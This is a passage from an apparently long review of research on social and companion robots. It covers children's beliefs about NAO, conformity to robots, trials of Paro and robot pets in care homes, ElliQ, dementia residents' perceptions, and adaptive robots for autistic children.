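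The study began with 17 people. One dropped out, and the researchers excluded two others who scored below 15 out of 30 on a test of cognitive function. Excluding them made sense for a study of healthy ageing, but it removed the people most likely to misunderstand the robot. Van Maris and colleagues cite an earlier study by Klamer and Allouch in which people with mild cognitive impairment gave a robot higher ratings on nearly every scale, although that study used a different robot and setting.

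Deception can also be playful. For *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), Kim, El-Helou and colleagues built a robot arm that imitates street vendors who keep snatching the cone away from the customer. They compared this with a plain handover, using data from 90 people who didn't expect any tricks. The tricks made the handover more enjoyable, but people trusted the robot less and felt less safe with it. So even deception that fits Coeckelbergh's comparison of robots with stage magic can reduce trust. This matters in care, where a robot that jokes with a resident may also need her to trust it with her walking frame. But the arm only pretended to hand over a cone, so the experiment provides little evidence about pretended affection.

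### Telling children what a robot lacks

One way to prevent false beliefs is to tell users what the robot can't do. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, tried this with 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine. Each child spent about 12 minutes with a NAO robot, which chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times.

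She explained to half the children what NAO lacked. When it asked about their favourite colour, she told them that robots don't have favourite things, because machines don't like or dislike anything. She said that NAO couldn't be happy or sad and didn't care whether it lost a game. She also demonstrated its limits by having the child answer "pizza" to a question for which its program contained only replies about fries and pancakes, and by turning it to face the wrong way, after which it carried on talking. The other children heard equally long remarks on topics such as fairy tales and football. NAO followed the same script with every child.

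Afterwards the children rated the robot on scales from 1 to 5:

| What the children rated | Average after unrelated remarks | Average after explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether NAO is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Whether NAO can think, choose and have feelings | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Whether NAO is like them | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Whether talking to NAO felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| How far they trusted NAO | 4.33 | 3.89 |
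| How close they felt to NAO | 3.89 | 3.75 |

All the differences except the one in closeness were statistically significant. The largest was in beliefs about NAO's mind, though part of it may only reflect memory, because children who had heard several times that NAO can't think for itself then rated the statement "Nao can think for itself". So Van Straten and colleagues checked the result on another scale worded less like the explanations, and the gap there was still large (3.53 against 2.22).

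The sense of being with a person changed much less. A child can apparently know that NAO feels nothing and still feel that somebody is there, which fits Berzuk and colleagues' argument that knowledge doesn't stop social responses. The result also suggests that children's friendly feelings don't depend much on a false belief. In a thesis summarised by the University of Amsterdam (2021), Van Straten similarly argued that children might get the benefits of a bond with a robot without anyone deceiving them about its abilities.

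The children's trust in NAO remained high even after the explanations, and one of the trust questions was whether NAO could keep a secret. The experimenter had told the children that NAO couldn't think, but not whether it might record them or who might listen. For a robot with an internet connection, a warning about recording and listening is more important, and it concerns the hidden abilities that worry Danaher most.

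In a later experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself gave the explanation. Some of the 276 children, aged eight to ten, heard it acknowledge that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. These children trusted the robot less than the others did, and this time they also felt less close to it. The analysis suggests that the information had these effects partly by making the robot seem less human.

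It isn't clear why closeness fell only in the second experiment. Hearing a robot admit that it has no feelings may be more off-putting than hearing an adult say so. But the second experiment also had almost twice as many children, so it could detect a smaller effect, and closeness had moved slightly in the same direction in the first. Van Straten's idea of a harmless, honest friendship may still be right, but honesty seems to make children feel less close to the robot.

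Neither experiment tested a one-sentence disclosure such as "I am a robot", which a disclosure law might require. The closest evidence comes from earlier research that van Straten and colleagues describe. Kory Westlund and colleagues introduced a robot to children as either a machine or a friend, and the introduction made no difference to how far the children said it could think or feel. In another study, children watched someone program a robot and still credited it with feelings and free will. Van Straten and colleagues point out that children see no contradiction in a machine built by people also having a mind.

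Telling children of this age only "I am a robot" therefore probably does little. "I can't tell when you're sad, and I won't miss you" should work better, because it corrects the belief that the robot understands and cares about them. This prediction rests on children who answered questions minutes after hearing 14 explanations, so the results don't show what they believed a month later. Someone with dementia might forget the explanation within hours. The robot would then have to keep repeating it, and each repetition could take away some of the comfort the robot provides, as Sharkey and Sharkey feared.

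### Sharing secrets and asking questions

Children might also grow closer to a robot that confides in them, as they do with friends. In *On sharing and caring*, Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2022) tested this with 293 children aged seven to ten in a science museum. The robot, NAO, told some children personal things about itself and gave others only factual information. It also asked some children questions, but did all the talking with others.

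When NAO confided in the children, they became no more likely to see it as a potential friend and less inclined to think it could understand their feelings. But children trusted NAO more if it had asked them questions, apparently because they thought it was better at understanding their thoughts, although it didn't need to understand anything to ask the questions.

A robot should ask a woman why she has refused her pill, because her reason matters. But if she responds as these children did, the question will also increase her trust in the robot, even if it cannot respond sensibly to her answer. She may not, since Van Straten and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults trusted a robot no more when it asked personal questions than when it asked factual ones. They also cite one in which high-school students felt closer to a robot that admitted to worry and loneliness. The effects of asking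 personal questions and disclosing feelings may therefore depend on age.

### Going along with robots

Trusting a robot is most harmful when the robot is wrong. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Children conform, adults resist*, using a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951. Participants look at a line and say which of three other lines is the same length. The answer is obvious, but on 12 of the 18 rounds everyone who speaks before them gives the same wrong answer.

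Sixty adults took the test alone, after three people secretly working with the researchers, or after three small humanoid robots. They made more mistakes when the people gave wrong answers, but not when the robots did. The researchers also tested 43 children aged seven to nine, about half of them alone and half with the robots. The children with robots did worse than those tested alone, but only on rounds when the robots were wrong.

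On those rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer. That figure leaves out the children's many correct answers, so it isn't the share of children who conformed. With two wrong lines to choose from, random mistakes would match the robots roughly half the time, so 74% is evidence of real but limited copying. The experiment also had no group of children who heard other children give wrong answers, so it can't show whether robots have more or less influence than classmates. Vollmer and colleagues add that the children may have deferred to the adult who brought the robots. A robot supplied by a school or clinic would have the same authority behind it.

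In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) review other studies of conformity to robots, which had conflicting results. People did conform in one of them, *Adults still can't resist* (2022). Pusceddu's team suspected that people would be easier to sway when a question had no clear answer, and that a robot that seemed to understand human values might have extra influence.

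In one experiment, 17 students and researchers at Ghent University sat between two Furhat robots, which are heads with projected faces. Participants chose which of two words better described a picture, heard each robot's choice and could then change their own. The experimenters had picked pictures that both words fitted about equally well. In a separate task, the "value-aware" robot related pictures to human life, for example by talking about parenthood and how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you. The other robot, describing a similar picture, said it liked the pastel colours.

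Fourteen of the 17 participants correctly identified the value-aware robot, and on average they rated it as more loyal. But it had no clear advantage in changing their minds:

| Who disagreed with the participant | How often the participant switched |
| --- | --- |
| Neither robot | 0% |
| Only the value-aware robot | 2.83% |
| Only the other robot | 1.02% |
| Both robots | 22.73% |

With 17 people making 21 choices each, these percentages amount to about three switches when the value-aware robot disagreed, one when the other robot did, and 15 when both did. Four switches are far too few to show whether apparent value awareness makes a robot more persuasive. The result for both robots disagreeing is firmer, and participants also took longer to answer in that case. Pusceddu and colleagues suggest that a robot that makes people hesitate could help them avoid a scam.

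The value-aware robot also had no information about each person's values, and made general remarks about parenthood to everyone. A robot with information that a woman cares most about staying in her own home could tell her that taking a pill will help her stay there, which is a much stronger form of influence than the experiment tested.

LLMs make such tailored arguments easy to produce. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) reported that research on LLM-driven robots had not yet measured whether people change their decisions to follow a robot's suggestions. It describes an earlier experiment in which people chose which of three charities would receive a euro, and the researchers recorded whether a robot called SociBot changed their choice. This is a better test than asking people whether they found the robot convincing. Still, giving a euro to a different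 charity costs the participant nothing, while taking or skipping a pill may affect a person's health.

A robot can also influence people by agreeing with them. None of these experiments compared a flattering robot with a frank one, but in the Ghent results, participants almost never changed their answer when at least one robot agreed with them, even if the other objected. If one robot's agreement is enough to settle people's doubts, a companion that always agrees could strengthen a bad decision as easily as a good one. To test this, researchers would need questions with right answers and a comparison group that reconsidered its answers without hearing from any robot.

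### What questionnaires miss

As well as using questionnaires, Van Maris and colleagues filmed their older participants, analysed their voices and measured their heart rate and skin conductance, hoping to detect stress or excitement that people didn't mention. *A New Perspective on Robot Ethics through Investigating Human–Robot Interactions* (2021) describes what happened.

People laughed a lot in the videos, but often at their own bad guesses about the length of the Great Wall of China rather than at Pepper's manner. Changes in voice varied from person to person. Heart rate did not differ between the emotive and neutral versions. The skin sensors gave unusable readings, although they had worked when the researchers tried them on themselves and their colleagues.

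Van Maris and colleagues concluded that there appear to be no adequate tools for determining the ethical effects of long-term contact between older adults and social robots. They asked whether developers should keep building such robots if nobody can measure the harm. Their study can't quite support so broad a conclusion, because they deliberately kept Pepper's emotions mild. The instruments may have missed an effect, or there may have been hardly any effect to find. But their case for better instruments is strong, particularly for ones that researchers have tried on older people and not just on laboratory staff.

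The researchers also discovered by accident that participants struggled to understand Pepper's speech, which hadn't happened in pilot tests. The participants blamed themselves, and the researchers added subtitles on the robot's tablet. People who blame themselves for a robot's faults may well rate it generously on a questionnaire.

Attachment is especially hard to measure this way. Van Maris and colleagues found no established questionnaire about attachment to robots, so they adapted one about attachment to consumer products, changing "I have a bond with this product" to "I have a bond with Pepper". Four participants later said they would miss the robot, but two of them had scored low on attachment. These two may have meant they would miss the visits, or the questionnaire may have failed to detect a bond.

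Research with children has better scales, three of which Van Straten, Kühne and colleagues (2020) developed and validated in *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation*. But a child who agrees that "Nao is a friend" after 12 minutes could mean a friend for the afternoon or one they would be hurt to lose.

Measuring deception raises a similar problem. Van Maris and colleagues inferred it from how humanlike and social Pepper seemed, using statements such as "Sometimes the robot seems to have real feelings". People could agree with that statement without being deceived, just as they can say that a film character seems to be dying without believing that the actor is. Researchers could test for deception more directly by asking people whether the robot feels anything when nobody is in the room, then checking whether their answers affect what they do,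 such as staying at home to keep it company.

Researchers could also look for signs of attachment in participants' behaviour. When the study ended, van Maris and colleagues gave participants a photograph of themselves with Pepper, along with the experimenter's contact details in case they wanted to see the robot again. Researchers could count how many people get in touch, and ask those who don't, a month later, whether they have thought about the robot.

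## Trials and long deployments in elder care

Van Maris and colleagues studied 14 healthy people for a few weeks. Other researchers have tested robots with hundreds of older people, many with dementia, in the places where they live. The robots held people's attention and may have eased some symptoms. But none of these studies compared a robot that adapted to its user's values with the same robot without that adaptation.

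### Paro switched on and switched off

Paro, the robotic seal, has had the most rigorous test. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They assigned whole homes at random, because residents of the same home might have come across each other's robots. In nine homes, 138 residents received a working Paro. In ten others, 140 residents received a Paro with its robotic features disabled, and in the remaining nine, 137 residents received usual care. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council paid for the trial, and Takanori Shibata, who invented Paro, lent five of the robots.

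Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant introduced Paro, a robotic seal, with a fixed script and let each resident do as they liked with it for 15 minutes. In earlier studies, a person had encouraged residents to play with Paro, so the benefits could have come from human company. Researchers filmed some of the sessions and timed how long residents looked at the seal, talked, showed pleasure or seemed agitated. Care staff separately rated each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks.

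The table gives the significant differences as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| What the researchers measured | Working Paro against switched-off Paro | Working Paro against usual care | Switched-off Paro against usual care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
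| More time looking at the seal | 0.61 | Not compared | Not compared |
| More talking | 0.29 | Not compared | Not compared |
| More pleasure | Not significant | 0.20 | Not significant |
| Less time showing no particular emotion | Not significant | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Less agitation on video | Not significant | 0.12 | Not significant |
| Less agitation in staff ratings | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

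The switched-off seal had the same fur and face as the working one and came with the same visit from an assistant, so any difference between the two groups came from Paro's movements and sounds. These made residents look at the seal more and talk somewhat more. The increase in looking was the largest effect in the trial, but it is weak evidence that the residents were better off, because most people will look at something that moves.

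The toy may still be less good for mood than Paro. The estimated difference in pleasure between the two seals ranged from slightly in the toy's favour to clearly in Paro's, so Paro's responses may have a benefit that the trial was too small to detect. In the first week, residents showed much more pleasure with the working seal than with the toy (0.59), but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy can be a good choice when money is short.

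The agitation results are hard to interpret because many staff didn't complete their ratings. The researchers filled the gaps with each resident's previous score, which may have hidden real changes. Residents in the Paro group showed more anger than those receiving usual care in weeks one and five. The anger came from a few residents, some of whom were upset because the session interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling the seal, or someone took it away.

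Of the 415 people who started, 386 were still in the study at week 15, five weeks after the last session. Of the 29 who left, 26 had died. There was little sign of lasting benefit at week 15.

### Pooled results on mood, agitation and loneliness

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, found 34 randomised trials published up to 2024, with 2,476 participants including children, and pooled the results for seven outcomes. Only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as delusions, anxiety and apathy in dementia, improved significantly. The effect was 0.44 on a scale very similar to Cohen's *d*, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.84. This result comes from six trials, and it is no longer significant if any one of five of them is left out.

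The pooled effect on agitation was 0.32 (interval −0.07 to 0.71). All four trials used Paro, and the data from one of them were for anxiety instead of agitation. The pooled effect on depression was 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49), from seven trials, some of them with children. Kim and Jeon rated the certainty of both results as very low.

Kim and Jeon also estimated the range in which the true effect would probably fall in a new setting. Even for neuropsychiatric symptoms, this range ran from −0.42, a harm, to 1.30, a very large benefit. A care home that buys a robot therefore can't assume that its residents will improve. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use.

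Reviews of how robots affect loneliness disagree, mainly because they include different kinds of studies. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, pooled 19 studies with 1,083 people and found a reduction in loneliness of 0.59. But only eight of the studies had a control group, and several tested voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. The reduction was larger in care homes than in people's own homes, perhaps because care home residents have less company. It also appeared larger in Japan than in the United States, but the Japanese result comes from a single study of six people.

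Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They suggest that these signs may be misleading, since a robot is unlikely to make people much lonelier. But studies in which the robot made no difference could still be missing, so their description of the evidence as "robust" seems too generous.

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* pooled ten studies of older people without cognitive impairment and found a reduction in loneliness of 0.35 from before the intervention to after it. The reduction was somewhat larger in the four studies with robots than in the six without, but the ranges overlapped heavily. People often volunteer for such studies when they feel particularly lonely, and some would have felt better a few weeks later anyway.

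The strictest of these reviews, *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, pooled only randomised trials. It found three on loneliness, with 190 people in total. Loneliness fell by 0.67 on average, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23. Three trials with such different results are not enough to tell whether these devices reduce loneliness.

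### Robot pets that stayed for months

Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, studied what happened when robots stayed in the homes, unlike in the Paro trial, where an assistant took the seal away after 15 minutes. In January 2020, they gave a Joy for All cat and dog to each of four care homes in Cornwall, England, and let the staff decide how to use them. Four similar homes carried on as usual for four months and then received robots too. The eight homes had 253 residents, and the researchers collected individual data on 83 of them.

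Over the first four months, neuropsychiatric symptoms decreased in the homes with robots and increased in the others, and the difference was significant. Staff in the robot homes also found the symptoms less disruptive to their work. Communication and challenging behaviour didn't differ significantly between the two groups of homes. At the end of the study, staff said 46 of the 54 residents who had interacted with a robot had benefited.

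This is an encouraging result for a cheap toy, but there are three reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The people who rated the symptoms worked in the homes and knew whether their home had robots. Bradwell and colleagues randomised eight homes but analysed the residents as if each had been randomised separately, which makes chance differences between homes look more meaningful than they are. The study also overlapped with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have affected some homes far more than others.

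Twenty of the 83 residents died before the four-month follow-up: 15 of the 41 in the robot homes and five of the 42 in the other homes. The trial gives no good reason to blame the robots, since 11 of the 15 deaths were in two homes that provided nursing care for people with severe dementia. But because furry robots that pass from lap to lap could spread an infection, the researchers had given the homes cleaning instructions, and they looked into the deaths. The deaths also affect the main result, because the analysis left out everyone who died, including any whose symptoms had got worse first.

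Kim and Jeon calculated an effect size of 1.05 for the Cornish robots, the largest effect among the six trials they pooled on neuropsychiatric symptoms. Their only significant result is no longer significant when this study is excluded.

The robot cats and dogs couldn't learn anything about a resident, so staff adapted how they were used, offering one to someone who was anxious or bored. As the pandemic spread, staff stopped passing the robots round in groups and tended to keep them for particular people at particular times. The residents who interacted with the robots had more severe dementia than those who didn't. Staff reported that interest lasted, but the researchers had to drop their symptom scales after four months, so the evidence for lasting interest comes from interviews.

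*Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* describes another trial, of 103 people, in which researchers gave nursing-home residents a companion robot called Kabochan, then withdrew it and compared the two periods. By week 16, caregivers were less distressed by residents' symptoms. At week 24, after the robot had gone, the symptoms came back. This supports the idea that the robot had been helping, but it also means that a home could leave residents worse off by withdrawing a robot after a few months.

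### ElliQ in New York and Hyodol in South Korea

ElliQ, a tabletop companion, adapts far more than a toy cat, but the studies of it are weaker. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in 15 programmes in the United States and Canada. Some of the programmes paid for the service, and the older people neither paid nor were paid. Dor Skuler, who heads the company that makes ElliQ, is a co-author of the paper.

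The best-known result comes from New York's state office for the aging, which reported a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users. This presumably means that 95% of them felt less lonely, since a 95% fall in loneliness itself is hard to believe. There was no control group. The figure covers only people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days, which excludes anyone who returned it sooner. The agency was also judging a programme it had chosen to run.

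A larger survey, which included some of the same New Yorkers, reached 278 users across the programmes, and 173 replied, on average more than nine months after registering. Of these, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, 74% said their quality of life was better or much better, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people. The 105 who didn't reply had used their robots less. ElliQ itself presented the survey, and some users may not have wanted to tell a companion that it hadn't helped them.

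Respondents had used ElliQ for about seven months on average, so it holds some people's interest. Their continued use does not show whether it made them less lonely. Many people receive a robot at a bad time, perhaps after a bereavement, and might have felt better nine months later without one. Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials.

ElliQ's software chooses what to suggest, and when, based on the user's interests, personality, habits and earlier reactions. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out that outsiders can't tell how it learns, because the software is proprietary. The company updates the software every three or four weeks, so a user who answers the survey after nine months has used several slightly different versions.

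The company judges users' trust by how often, how regularly and how deeply they talk to ElliQ, but these measure use, which can differ from trust. A woman with few other people to talk to might use the robot all day without trusting it, and another might trust it completely but want to hear from it only at breakfast. If the software treats the second woman's silence as a problem, it will adapt by starting conversations she doesn't want. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that some users were surprised or annoyed by how often ElliQ started conversations. They found that ElliQ suits people who live alone and don't see themselves as socially active.

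Results for Hyodol, the Korean care doll, are less favourable. One study used data from the dolls to sort users into three groups by how they engaged with them. Loneliness and depression fell in some groups, but not significantly, according to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*. Even a significant fall would have been hard to interpret, because people who use the doll every day may differ in other ways from those who rarely use it.

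The same review describes a two-month study of an AI care robot with more positive results. Half of the 60 participants, all older people living alone, used the robot, and the other half formed a control group. Isolation, loneliness and depression improved more in the robot group. In interviews, users credited the robot's company and the return of a daily routine. Any robot that talks at regular times could help restore a routine, whether or not it knows what its user cares about.

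Public agencies could get better evidence at little extra cost. A city with 1,000 robots to hand out rarely delivers them all in one week, so it could choose the delivery order by lottery and compare the first 500 people to receive one with those still waiting.

### Robots that use language models

Researchers have mostly tested whether older people like robots with language models and can use them. In their 2026 review, Qiu and colleagues found little evidence of change on established measures of health or care.

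Blavette and colleagues, a French team, tested a robot in their geriatric day-care unit and improved it in stages. Its acceptability score rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30, and its usability score from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100. The robot misunderstood people less often after the team added Vicuna-13B, an open language model from 2023. But they made other changes as well, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the language model.

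A robot gave residents of a retirement home cognitive exercises for five weeks. Their descriptions of pictures became richer, and they repeated themselves less when listing words. Practice alone could explain both changes. Delays and speech problems interrupted some sessions. In another deployment, the robot often failed to identify what users meant and gave stock replies instead.

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a companion robot that researchers showed to 17 older people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. Participants liked the idea of company, but complained about slow replies, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation. They also worried about privacy and about the robot replacing people. Newer models should reduce the problems with conversation, but they won't resolve the questions of who can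 read the conversations or whether relatives will visit less.

A drawing study by Bossema and colleagues shows most clearly what users wanted from an adaptive robot. Older adults made pictures with a robot that used GPT-4o to look at the drawing and suggest additions. They preferred to act as curators, approving or rejecting the robot's ideas, rather than hand over the decisions, even though only a picture was at stake. People may likewise prefer a robot that adapts to their values to ask, "Shall I stop reminding you before breakfast?" rather than stop without asking.

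### Evidence about adapting to the person

The trials mostly tested each robot as a whole, and a robot can help people without adapting to them. For each case, the table lists what varied from person to person and a comparison that would show whether that variation helped.

| Robot | What varied between users | Who or what varied it | A comparison that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paro in Australia | At most, the name or sounds it had learned | The robot | A Paro that has learned from this resident, or from a different one |
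| Cats and dogs in Cornwall | Who had the robot, and when | Care staff | Staff judgement, or a fixed timetable |
| ElliQ | The timing and content of suggestions | The maker's software | Suggestions based on this user, or on a randomly chosen user |
| Robots with language models | Replies, and sometimes topics | The language model | A robot that remembers the user, or one that starts afresh each day |

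Paro can learn its name, but the Australian residents had it for only 15 minutes at a time and presumably shared the robots, so each robot would have learned little about any one resident. Comparing Paro with a switched-off seal shows what its responses add, but not whether responses that fit a particular resident work better than others.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits of a robot depend on who gets it. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that in one ten-week Paro programme, residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more. The researchers recommended reserving Paro for people with low or moderate agitation. In another study in the same review, care professionals worked out specific uses for Paro, and residents' moods improved after using it. Both findings favour matching the robot to the person,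 but the first concerns symptoms rather than values, and the second study did not compare the matched robot with an unmatched one.

Other evidence gives little sign that more adaptable robots do more good. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference in loneliness between pet robots, humanoids and voice assistants, although talking devices can usually adjust to their users in more ways than pet robots can. However, they compared results from different studies, and the margins of error were so wide that they could have missed a large advantage for either pet robots or talking devices.

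A direct test of value adaptation would start by asking each participant what matters to them. Half the participants would then get a robot set up with their own answers, and the other half would get an identical robot set up with someone else's. All the robots would stay within limits that protect everyone's safety, and the two groups would differ only in whose answers were used.

Such a trial would also need to measure different outcomes. Loneliness, agitation and disruption to staff are reasonable to measure, but they partly reflect what families and care homes want from a robot. Suppose a woman values her solitude, and the robot learns to leave her alone in the afternoons. Her loneliness score might not change, and the maker would see her use the robot less. To find out whether the robot had served her well, researchers would have to ask whether she felt in control of her day and check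 whether the robot obeyed when she said no.

### What people with dementia took the robots to be

A robot that helps someone may do so partly because she mistakes it for something else. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, looked for signs of this in 26 studies with 558 people. The largest study, with 138 participants, seems to have followed the residents who had the working Paro in Moyle's trial. Wang and colleagues found six common ways of responding:

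- People attributed biological traits to the robot. They thought one was sick when someone had switched it off, and asked what others ate.
- They gave it a gender or an age. One person guessed that Pepper was 11 or 12.
- They credited it with thoughts and feelings. A man called Max took Paro's movements and cooing as proof that it liked him.
- They gave it a social role, such as pet, child or student.
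- They felt sorry for it and looked after it. A woman with severe dementia seemed to check a crying baby robot's nappy.
- They changed their minds about what it was, sometimes from one day to the next.

Most of these responses don't prove that anyone was deceived. People without dementia also talk to robots and pity them. One care-home resident plainly knew that a robot cat wasn't real but still felt for it, saying, "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!" The woman with the baby robot more likely believed it was a baby, but it's hard to be sure from a description of what she did.

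Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on two kinds of thinking. Fast, automatic thinking reacts to a purr or a face as if it came from something alive, and slower thinking can then correct that impression. Someone who knowingly plays along chooses to ignore the correction, but dementia can prevent the correction. Wang and colleagues regard deception as a problem in the second case. The distinction is useful, but the studies they reviewed didn't measure either kind of thinking and mostly relied on what researchers and carers noticed. The review also left out papers that didn't describe people's reactions, so it can't show how common false beliefs are.

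Some of the mistakes were upsetting. People who thought a robot cat was meowing for something became distressed when they couldn't provide it. When staff took a robot dog away to clean it and change the batteries, one woman screamed and went looking for it as if she had lost a pet.

People's beliefs about the robot may have depended on what others told them, but only seven of the 26 papers describe how the robot was introduced. In four, it was clearly presented as a robot. In another, staff treated it like a human baby. The other two were more ambiguous. In one of these, staff introduced the same robot as a floor cleaner at some times and as a cat at others.

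Thirteen papers describe what facilitators said about the robot during sessions. Facilitators gave neutral or truthful explanations at least some of the time in eight of these papers, and kept up the illusion that the robot was alive in five. One facilitator told Max that Paro, a robotic seal, seemed to like him, and the people who spoke through a remote-controlled robot called Telenoid often used a voice changer to sound like a child. Max's belief that the seal liked him may therefore have come partly from the staff. Even if a maker designs a robot not to deceive people, it can't control what facilitators say about it.

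Facilitators also adapted to each person. When a woman asked whether Paro was a seal, her relative asked her where she thought it came from, and she guessed somewhere cold. This spared her a correction but avoided her direct question. Wang and colleagues recommend introducing a robot by what it does, for example by mentioning the sensors in its whiskers, and checking how the person is that day. If the person then treats the robot as alive, they would let carers go along with this without encouraging the belief.

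None of the 26 papers reports a debriefing, in which researchers explain afterwards what the robot was and ask what the participant had thought. The researchers may have held debriefings and not mentioned them. For someone with severe dementia, an explanation might cause distress and soon be forgotten. But more than half of the participants whose dementia severity was reported had a mild form, and many of them could probably have said whether they had been fooled and whether they minded.

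## Trials and long deployments with children and in therapy

A parent, teacher or therapist, rather than the child, usually chooses the robot and decides what it should teach. Robots have coached autistic children at home for a month at a time, and in randomised trials robot-assisted therapy has done about as well as ordinary therapy. The robots that adapted by themselves adjusted to how well a child performed, but none learned what the child cared about.

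### A month with a robot at home

Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018), in *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, studied 12 families, each with a child aged 6 to 12 who had autism spectrum disorder (ASD). Each family had an early version of Jibo, a tabletop robot with animated eyes, next to a large touch screen. For 30 days, the child spent half an hour a day with the robot and a caregiver, usually the mother. The robot told a story, then led three games. In one game, the child and caregiver took turns designing a rocket and describing it so that the other could rebuild it without seeing it. The robot also looked from the child to the screen and then to the caregiver, in the hope that the child's eyes would follow.

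The robot adjusted the difficulty of each game with a simple rule. The next round was harder if the child got more than 75% of the answers right, easier if the child got fewer than 25% right, and otherwise at the same level. The children completed about 23 sessions on average and played for nearly as long at the end of the month as at the beginning.

In the main test, a researcher played with the child away from the robot and gave six prompts during play, such as calling the child's name or looking at something to see whether the child looked too. The prompts test joint attention, the ability to share interest in something with another person. The averages below come from the nine children with usable results.

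| When the researcher tested the children | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.9 |
| The day it arrived | 15.7 |
| The last day of the programme | 20.9 |
| 30 days after the programme ended | 18.2 |

Scores rose by a statistically significant amount during the month with the robot. A month later, about half of that gain had gone, and the scores no longer differed significantly from those on the day the robot arrived. If the robot caused the gain, families may need to keep using it, or something else, to preserve the benefit.

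The study had no control group, but the children's scores hadn't risen in the month before the robot came, which makes it less likely that they improved simply by growing up or getting used to the test. The caregiver's contribution is harder to rule out. For a month, these children had up to half an hour a day of a parent's undivided attention, and the researchers gave their siblings robotic toys to stop them interrupting. Scassellati and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the robot's effect from that of the rest of the programme. A fair comparison would need other families to play the same games for the same amount of time with a parent but without the robot.

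### Learning each child's level

Under a fixed rule, a score of 75% has the same effect for every child. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) tested a robot that worked out the right level for each child by trial and error. Seventeen autistic children aged three to seven had it at home for about six weeks on average. The robot, Kiwi, said it was a space explorer who needed help getting back to its planet, and the children helped by playing counting and sorting games on a tablet.

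Kiwi used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn the most reward. Each game had five levels. If the child made no more than five mistakes, the program earned the number of the level, and otherwise it lost that number. So if a child keeps within five mistakes with probability *p*, the average reward is:

average reward = level × (2*p* − 1)

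If a boy succeeds at level 2 nine times out of ten but at level 4 only half the time, level 2 gives an average reward of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and level 4 gives none, so the robot settles on level 2. Once he succeeds at level 4 eight times out of ten, its average reward rises to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and the robot moves him up. A separate formula determined how much help to give after a mistake. Strong hints reduced the program's reward, but by less as the child's mistakes and requests for help added up.

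The robot's choice of level began to settle only after more than 100 games, or around ten sessions. Until then, it could learn that a game was too hard only by letting the child struggle with it. Among the seven children with good enough video, those whose best level was low were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that these children had to sit through too many hard games before the robot found their level. This kind of learning may therefore mainly disadvantage the children who find the games hardest.

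The children gained about seven points on each of two standard maths tests, with effect sizes of 0.53 and 0.54 on Cohen's scale. But this study had no control group either, and all the children were in full-time education or therapy. They also improved whether or not the robot had settled on a level for them, so the gains are weak evidence for personalisation. A better test would compare the personalised robot with the same robot using randomly chosen levels.

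Adjusting the level doesn't help if the child has stopped paying attention. *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children* (Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2020) used recordings of seven of these children to test whether software could detect this. The children were engaged 65% of the time. One child's engagement fell from 82% in the first tenth of the recordings to 19% in the last. Jain and colleagues found that engagement fell for all seven, but Clabaugh and colleagues, who compared sessions instead of tenths, reported no trend.

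Software trained on data from other children detected 61% of the moments when a child was disengaged, compared with 45% for software trained on the early part of the child's own recordings, perhaps because the child's behaviour and surroundings changed later. After the sessions, Jain and colleagues also used the recordings to test a rule for when the robot should try to regain a child's attention. The robot would have acted during 73% of long lapses, but also during 15% of the periods when the child was paying attention.

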